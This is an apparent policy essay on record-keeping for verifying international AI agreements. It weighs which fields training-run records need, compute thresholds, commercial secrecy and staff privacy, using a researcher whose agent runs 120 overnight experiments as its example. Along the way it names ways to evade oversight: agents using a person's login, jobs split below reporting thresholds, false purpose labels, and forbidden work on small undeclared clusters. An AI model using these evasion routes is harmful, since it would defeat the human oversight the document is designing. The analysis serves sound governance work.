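A laboratory could adopt delegation records voluntarily, but an inspector could not rely on finding them at every site. Negotiators would have to decide which fields all laboratories must keep, and that depends on what the agreement forbids. The proposals published so far contain a lot about chips and research topics but very little about individual runs.

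### What existing proposals would require

The preamble of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft, would have states express support for "privacy-preserving methods of monitoring compliance with hardware regulations". A later draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The coalition would measure training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside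 monitored facilities.

Three articles of MIRI's draft are relevant to experiment records. Under Article VII, operators would declare what their chips are doing, and the coalition's technical body could rerun some of the declared work to check the declarations. Article VIII restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training methods that avoid monitoring, and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The technical body would classify each restricted activity as either *controlled*, meaning governments monitor it and make it available for review, or *prohibited*. Article IX lists ways to check compliance, including interviews with researchers, tracking of their employment, and auditors stationed at selected organisations. The version of Article IX on *If Anyone Builds It*, the website of a related book, adds tracking of researchers' whereabouts. Neither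 version mentions job records or experiment trackers.

Scher's 2026 catalogue comes closer, because three of its 28 mechanisms would use a laboratory's records directly. A duty to keep records and disclose them on request would cover meeting notes, code changes and "compute workloads". AI-assisted code review could extend to experiment logs. Chip-use monitoring would classify work by characteristics such as power draw, memory use and the user's organisation. These are kinds of evidence, not the specific fields a record must contain. A laboratory could satisfy a duty to disclose compute workloads by handing over the accounting rows for Mira's night, even though those rows list only her.

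Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification, each of which could check compliance on its own if fully developed:

1. Security features inside AI chips, which could sign certificates of the code and data behind each model.
2. Network taps, which record data passing between chips.
3. Sensors outside the chips, which measure things like power use.
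4. Whistleblower programmes.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. National intelligence.

The first three layers would test a laboratory's declarations of how it used its chips. Baker and colleagues propose that a declaration include model weights, training and usage data, training code, and technical details such as intermediate results. This list covers much more of an experiment's content than a scheduler records, but it omits the person or agent who launched the experiment. They also limit their scope to work that uses thousands of chips for several months, which excludes the work of Mira's agent, which used ten chips for four hours.

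The most specific list of run-level fields comes from software security. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed claims about each training run, covering its data, code, software environment, settings, type of chip, start and end times, and output files. The claims are meant to let a company that downloads a model check where it came from, and the company doesn't need to know whether a person or an agent chose the settings to do that.

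Rerunning the work would not show who picked the 200 steps either, because the result would be the same whoever had picked them. If inspectors repeated the forty-seventh run from its declared code and data, they should get an error close to 3.41, which would be good evidence that the laboratory had declared the right code. They would not get an identical model file, because training involves randomness that a rerun cannot reproduce exactly. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concludes that a mismatch in the files therefore "proves nothing".

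### Four possible rules

An agreement on automated research could take at least four forms, and each needs different fields.

If a treaty bans agent-initiated runs, the inspector has to know who chose each run. The most important fields are therefore those that lead to the conversation in which a person or agent chose the experiment: the submitting identity, the agent's session, the person the agent acted for, and the earlier run or instruction that led to this one. The run's purpose hardly matters, because the ban covers an agent-initiated run even if it improves a spam filter.

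A cap on agents' compute requires less detail about each run but depends on complete records. Suppose agents may use at most 25% of a laboratory's research computing, and the laboratory uses 1,000,000 GPU-hours in one month. Jobs from agents' accounts used 240,000 GPU-hours, and jobs with no recorded account type used another 50,000. The agents' share is between 24% and 29%, so the inspector can't tell whether the laboratory kept to the cap. The treaty would also have to specify whether the cap covers the training runs that agents launch, the computing that runs the agents themselves, or both.

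If the rule is that a person must approve every run, the record needs the approver's identity, the time of approval and the settings the approver saw. The inspector can then check that the approval came before the start time. With a hash of the approved settings, the inspector could also detect a later change, such as a warm-up of 400 steps when the approver had agreed to 200.

Fourth, a treaty could ban certain research topics, whoever does the work, as MIRI's draft would. What a run contained would then matter more than who launched it. Suppose Mira invents a much more efficient way to train general-purpose models. She writes all the code, picks every setting and launches the run herself. Complete identity fields would show this, and the run would still break the rule. Now suppose an agent at the same laboratory chooses and launches 500 runs to improve a model that reads X-rays. These runs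 would probably be legal even if nobody at the laboratory knew about them, because MIRI's draft exempts research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis.

To enforce a topic ban, an inspector mainly needs a run's code, its purpose, and the models that went into it and came out of it. Names help the inspector decide whom to interview, but a record with good descriptions of the content and no names would be much more useful than one with names and no good descriptions.

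| Rule | Most important fields | Fields that matter least |
|---|---|---|
| No agent-initiated runs | Submitting identity, agent session, delegating person, parent run | Purpose, models produced |
| Cap on agents' compute | Type of submitting identity, compute | Purpose, approval, code version |
| Human approval of every run | Approval, times, code version | Purpose, models produced |
| No research on banned topics | Code version, purpose, models used and produced, parent run | Submitting identity, approval |

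Mira's overnight experiments show how hard it would be to apply the fourth rule to single runs. Article VIII restricts improvements to training methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities". The longer warm-up lowered her model's error from about 3.43 to 3.41, too small a change to call significant. But laboratories build large improvements partly out of small ones, and an inspector can judge whether an improvement was significant only after seeing the result, when the research is already done.

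Scher suggests that laboratories register their plans for controlled research in advance. Mira could register a plan to test warm-up lengths on small models, and each of the 120 records could carry the plan's number. An agent that chooses experiments as it goes could not list them beforehand, so its plan would have to give a topic and limits instead. If the agent then rewrote the optimiser, the inspector could compare the code with the plan and see that the agent had exceeded those limits.

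### The minimum fields

An agreement could combine several of these rules, and negotiators may tighten it later, but fields that nobody kept can't be recovered. The fields listed below would therefore support all four rules. Each helps answer a question, but also has a weakness and imposes a burden.

| Field | Question it answers | Who or what fills it | How it can mislead | Secret it may expose |
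|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | Which records describe the same run? | Machine | One job can contain many runs | How many experiments the laboratory does |
| Submitting identity and its type | Did the request come from the account of a person, an agent or a fixed program? | Machine, using a list of accounts | An agent can use a person's login | How many agents the laboratory uses |
| Agent model and session | Which agent took part, and where is its transcript? | Machine | Blank if a person submits the agent's choice | Unreleased models, and ideas in the transcript |
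| Delegating person | For whom did the agent act? | Machine, from a login | The person may have given only a vague goal | Who works on what |
| Approval | Who agreed to the run, when, and to which settings? | Person, with the time added by machine | People can approve without reading | How carefully named staff work |
| Parent run | Which run, sweep or instruction led to this one? | Machine if software launched it, otherwise a person | Ideas can pass between runs without a link | The direction of the research |
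| Code version | What did the run execute? | Machine | It can omit unsaved changes | The method itself |
| Purpose category | Which programme of work did the run serve? | Person | The label can be false or careless | Product plans |
| Models used and produced | Which models went in, and which came out? | Machine | A file's hash does not show how anyone made it | Models the company has not announced |
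| Compute | How many chips did the run use, and for how long? | Machine | It can omit the agent's own computing | The size of the largest training runs |
| Times | When did someone approve, submit, start and finish the run? | Machine | A restart can reset them | The pace of work, and staff hours |
| Change history | Who altered the record, and what was there before? | Machine | The laboratory may control the log | Mistakes and abandoned projects |

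The run identifier must exist before the scheduler creates a job number, because the conversation and the commit are recorded first. The agent platform could create an identifier when the agent proposes an experiment and pass it to the version-control system, the scheduler and the tracker. The inspector would then find all six records of the forty-seventh run with one search. For work without an agent, the command that submits the job could create the identifier.

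The treaty should let the "parent run" field contain either a run or an instruction. Mira's forty-eighth run might follow from the forty-seventh, but the first run of the night followed from her message. The treaty would also need to define "parent", because a laboratory could otherwise list the same one for every run. A reasonable definition is the latest run or message that the person or agent relied on when choosing the new run, although even an honest agent might not know which of 47 earlier results mattered most.

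The purpose category would work better as a fixed list than as free text, because notes are unreliable. The list could include the topics in Article VIII, named applications, safety research, evaluation and routine maintenance. Mira's night could still fit two of these categories. Jackson asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to distinguish routine AI development from systems that truly improve themselves. The list would need to define that distinction, because a laboratory could describe almost any experiment on training as routine.

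Mislabeling would be riskier for a laboratory if several people had to vouch for its labels. Scher proposes that five or more employees from different divisions periodically sign a statement that no restricted research is under way. If the statement also covered the purpose labels, a manager who wanted to tag frontier experiments as "product" would need help from people who might refuse or report the mislabeling.

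The model field needs two lists. The first would cover the model the run trained or started from and any model that generated its training data or chose its settings, and the second would cover the models the run produced. A hash can identify each file exactly, but *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* notes that a checkpoint's hash contains no information about the process that produced it. The inspector would need the run identifier next to the hash to trace the file back to the code, data and earlier model that went into it.

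*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that shows how part of the change history could work. An engineer submits a training job to a platform, which records signed hashes of the files involved. Someone who later receives the dataset or trained model can check it against the recorded hash. The same method would show whether the wording of a purpose label had been changed, but not whether the label was true when it was recorded.

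The treaty would also have to set a retention period for all of these fields, and that period should be longer than the longest gap between inspections. If inspectors come every two years, a laboratory that deletes job records after 12 months could show them records from only the second year.

### Small experiments and reporting thresholds

Governments might want to exempt small runs, as MIRI's draft does for training below 10^22 FLOP. Evidence on how much compute it takes to develop new ideas suggests that such an exemption would cover much important research.

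Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used. For each one, he read the paper that introduced it, added up the computing used in the experiments, and estimated the speed of the hardware. Limiting hardware to eight H100s would still have allowed about half of the innovations, and so would limiting total operations to roughly the number OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Scher puts the halfway point at around 10^21 FLOP.

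If Mira's GPUs are H100s, her 40 GPU-hours could have supplied at most 1.44 × 10^20 FLOP, using Barnett's figure of about 10^15 operations per second for an H100. Each of the 120 runs would then have used at most 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP.

| Possible reporting threshold | Mira's night | Would she have to report it? |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP in one run | At most 1.2 × 10^18 | No, each run is over 8,000 times too small |
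| 10^22 FLOP under one instruction | At most 1.44 × 10^20 | No, the night is about 70 times too small |
| 10^21 FLOP under one instruction | At most 1.44 × 10^20 | No, the night is about seven times too small |
| More than eight H100s at once | Ten | Yes |

She meets the last threshold only because she let the agent use ten GPUs. If she had limited it to eight, she would have waited an hour longer and would not have had to report anything.

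Experiments on this small scale can produce important results. Barnett estimates that the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total. Mira's agent used more than that in one night, even if her GPUs ran at only 40% of their top speed. A compute threshold low enough to cover the transformer experiments would also cover most projects at a laboratory.

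A threshold in FLOP would also miss research that needs little total computation. Nine of Barnett's 36 innovations required almost none, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and researchers only had to run them briefly. Some still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model across many chips, was tested on hardware with about the combined speed of 50 H100s, so a rule that counted chips would have caught it.

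Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, but the projects behind them used more computing, some of it on failures. If a laboratory had to add up every run in a project, more than half of the 36 might have crossed the halfway threshold. But researchers who wanted to stay below it could plan smaller experiments and stop bad ones sooner. Barnett's sample also leaves out work on models after pretraining and anything companies kept secret.

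Among new innovations that used a significant amount of computing, the amount used has been growing by about 2.5 times a year. If that continued until 2028, the typical innovation of this kind would use 10^24 FLOP and hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. A threshold set today might therefore catch a larger share of future work. Relying on this seems unwise, because a treaty would give researchers a new reason to look for ideas they could test with little computing.

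A better approach would be to require records for every run on a declared cluster and use thresholds only to decide what a laboratory must report automatically. Mira's laboratory would then keep all 120 records but might send the inspectors only a monthly total. If a large training run in December used her longer warm-up, the inspectors could ask for the details. The threshold for automatic reports should apply to all the runs under one instruction or project, since an agent can divide almost any amount of work into 20-minute jobs.

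### Facility records in chemical and nuclear inspections

States have agreed to keep and disclose facility records before. According to Scher, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to declare relevant activities to the body that enforces it, and to let its inspectors see facility records and interview staff. This is a good precedent for a general duty of this kind, because chemical companies have trade secrets too.

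The precedent is weaker for the purpose field. The Chemical Weapons Convention relies partly on lists of chemicals, and an inspector who doubts a plant's records can test a sample. An inspector can also test the model and code from a training run, but no test can determine whether Mira meant her warm-up for a small product or for next year's largest model.

Nuclear safeguards are a closer comparison for the compute field. A nuclear plant's operator records the material that enters, leaves and remains, and inspectors compare these records with their own measurements. Baker and colleagues propose a similar method for AI chips, called compute accounting, in which the inspector adds up the declared work and checks whether it accounts for everything the chips did.

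A cluster of 1,000 GPUs can supply 720,000 GPU-hours in 30 days. If the job records account for 600,000 and sensors show that the chips were idle for another 110,000, then 10,000 GPU-hours of work have no record, enough for 250 nights like Mira's. The laboratory would have to explain them. This check does not depend on any single record being true, which makes compute the strongest field in the list. It would be much less useful for finding one missing night, because a sensor error of 1% of the cluster's capacity would be 7,200 GPU-hours, or 180 such nights.

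Sensors may also show what kind of work the chips were doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, found that measuring a GPU's electric current from outside can reveal training hidden among declared work, provided the inspector has a complete and honest recording of the declared work for comparison.

Inspectors can check a plant's uranium or a cluster's GPU-hours against a total. They can't do the same for the identity fields, which record whether a person or an agent made each decision, because there is no fixed total of decisions. If the records credit a researcher with 50 choices that her agent made, the error won't cause a discrepancy anywhere else in the accounts.

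A laboratory should also have to explain its fields. An inspector who receives a column headed "orig_type" with values from 0 to 6 cannot interpret it without a list of what the numbers mean. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar requirement under START I, a 1991 agreement on nuclear missiles. They shared almost all the data that their missiles transmitted during test flights, and, according to Scher and colleagues, each side also had to provide any playback equipment and formatting information needed to interpret the data.

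### Cost and commercial secrecy

Laboratories would probably object first to the work of keeping these records. Machines would do most of it, since they fill nine of the twelve fields completely. If each record took two kilobytes, even 3.6 million runs a day would produce about seven gigabytes, which is very little for a company that trains large models. Keeping every checkpoint would be far more expensive, so the treaty could require a hash of each model and let the laboratory delete the model file after a fixed time.

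The larger burden would be on people's time. If Mira spent ten seconds choosing a purpose for each of 120 runs, she would lose 20 minutes, and would soon pick whatever was at the top of the list. She could instead choose a purpose once, when she instructs the agent, and the runs could inherit it. The agent would have to ask her again before working on something else. Small groups might be exempt from these duties. Under MIRI's draft, a university team with eight H100s could operate outside the monitored facilities, although the ban on certain topics would still apply to its work.

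Secrecy is a more serious objection. Baker and colleagues note that declarations of how a company uses its chips would contain its most valuable property, including its models and algorithms. The code version, the agent's transcript and the parent run would together show a rival how the company's research had developed, including which failures to avoid repeating.

International inspectors usually promise confidentiality. The International Atomic Energy Agency's standard agreements, for example, require it to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". MIRI's draft has a similar clause, but it would also require the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it received, unfiltered. That would worry any American or Chinese company, because if OpenAI's run records went to that body, the Chinese government would receive them too.

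It would therefore be safer to leave the records at the laboratory and let inspectors take away only their findings. Baker and colleagues describe secure computers, open to inspection by both sides, that would run a test on the confidential data and release only a small result such as "pass" or "fail". For instance, an inspector could learn whether every run by an agent's account had an approval dated before its start, without seeing any code. But the secure hardware is not ready, and a test can only find the violations that its designers thought of.

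Hashes could protect some of the text. *Inspectable AI for Science* (2026) describes a system for writing with AI that logs the model, its settings and hashes of each prompt and response, so that an outsider can verify a document without reading the rest. But a hash does not protect text well if the text is easy to guess. If a rival knew everything in the settings file except the warm-up length, it could hash the file with each whole number up to 1,200 and see which hash matched. The laboratory could prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing and showing that number only to the inspector.

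Even if all the text in a record were hidden, a rival could tell from the compute and time fields when a company had started a very large training run and how many experiments came before it. Monthly totals would hide most of this, but they would also hide the details that an inspector needs to find a single forbidden run. Negotiators could reasonably disagree about how much detail to require, and the answer may differ between the four rules, because totals could be mostly enough for a cap on agents' compute but not for a topic ban.

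### Staff privacy and careless approvals

After a year, the fields about people could show a manager or a government when each researcher works, how many of their experiments fail and how quickly they read. Scher warns that verification without safeguards could become a tool for political repression or excessive surveillance.

A treaty could require permanent codes instead of names. An inspector could see that person 318 had approved 3,000 runs in a month, and ask for the name only with a good reason. The laboratory or its government would have to hold the list of names, so this would protect Mira from foreign inspectors but not from her employer. Alternatively, the treaty could require the name of only one responsible supervisor per project. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* points out that financial regulation has long required firms to name supervisors for their automated systems.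 A supervisor's name would be enough to assign blame but not to enforce a ban on agent-initiated runs, because the inspector would still need to find the conversation in which someone chose the run.

The approval field has the same weakness as the approval test, because people can click "approve" without reading what they are approving. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, warns in Cybernews' *AI self-improvement tests the limits of human control* that engineers can become "rubber stamps" because they cannot check agents' work in time.

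The record could make careless approval easier to detect by including how long the settings were on the screen and how many requests the person approved in the same hour. Five seconds is too short to understand a change to an optimiser, though it might be enough for a new random seed. A long display time doesn't prove that the person read the settings, since they may have left the page open while away.

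Inspectors could test the approvers by adding 20 faulty proposals to the next 1,000, such as a learning rate a thousand times too high or an experiment on a forbidden topic. If a person approved all 20, their other approvals would be weak evidence of careful review. Cao suggests measuring oversight by how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it could be. Either measure would be better evidence than a field that contains "approved" 1,000 times. The laboratory would have to cooperate without warning its staff and cancel the faulty runs before they wasted any computing.

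A rule that required fewer approvals might improve each one. If Mira had to approve a plan at the start and review the results after every 30 runs, she would make five decisions that night instead of 120, and could spend ten minutes on each. But she would have to be awake for them, which would remove much of the benefit of leaving an agent to work overnight.

### Clusters that nobody declared

These fields cover only the systems that a laboratory has shown to inspectors. A company could keep perfect records for its main cluster and run forbidden experiments in a rented warehouse.

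For small experiments, it might not even need to hide the chips. MIRI's draft allows up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, and about half of the innovations Barnett studied needed no more than eight. Illegal research could therefore run on legal hardware, and nobody would have a duty to keep records of the runs. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world. Lowering the limit to four would slow research, but Mira's overnight work would still take only ten hours.

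Inspectors would have to look for such projects in other ways. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the most promising. MIRI's draft also provides for inspections of suspected sites, with access within 24 hours. These inspections would need the consensus of a council whose first members are the United States and China, so either country could apparently block an inspection on its own territory.

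Run records could still help later, because developers would have to test a small-scale method on a large cluster, which is much harder to hide. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code of training runs on monitored clusters for methods that nobody had used before. With the parent-run field, they could also check where a method came from. Most new methods would have been tested first in smaller runs, like the 120 from Mira's night. If a laboratory's largest training run used an unfamiliar optimiser and the records contained no earlier test of it, the inspectors would have a reason to ask who had tested it and on what machines. The laboratory might have taken the idea from a published paper, which would be easy to check.
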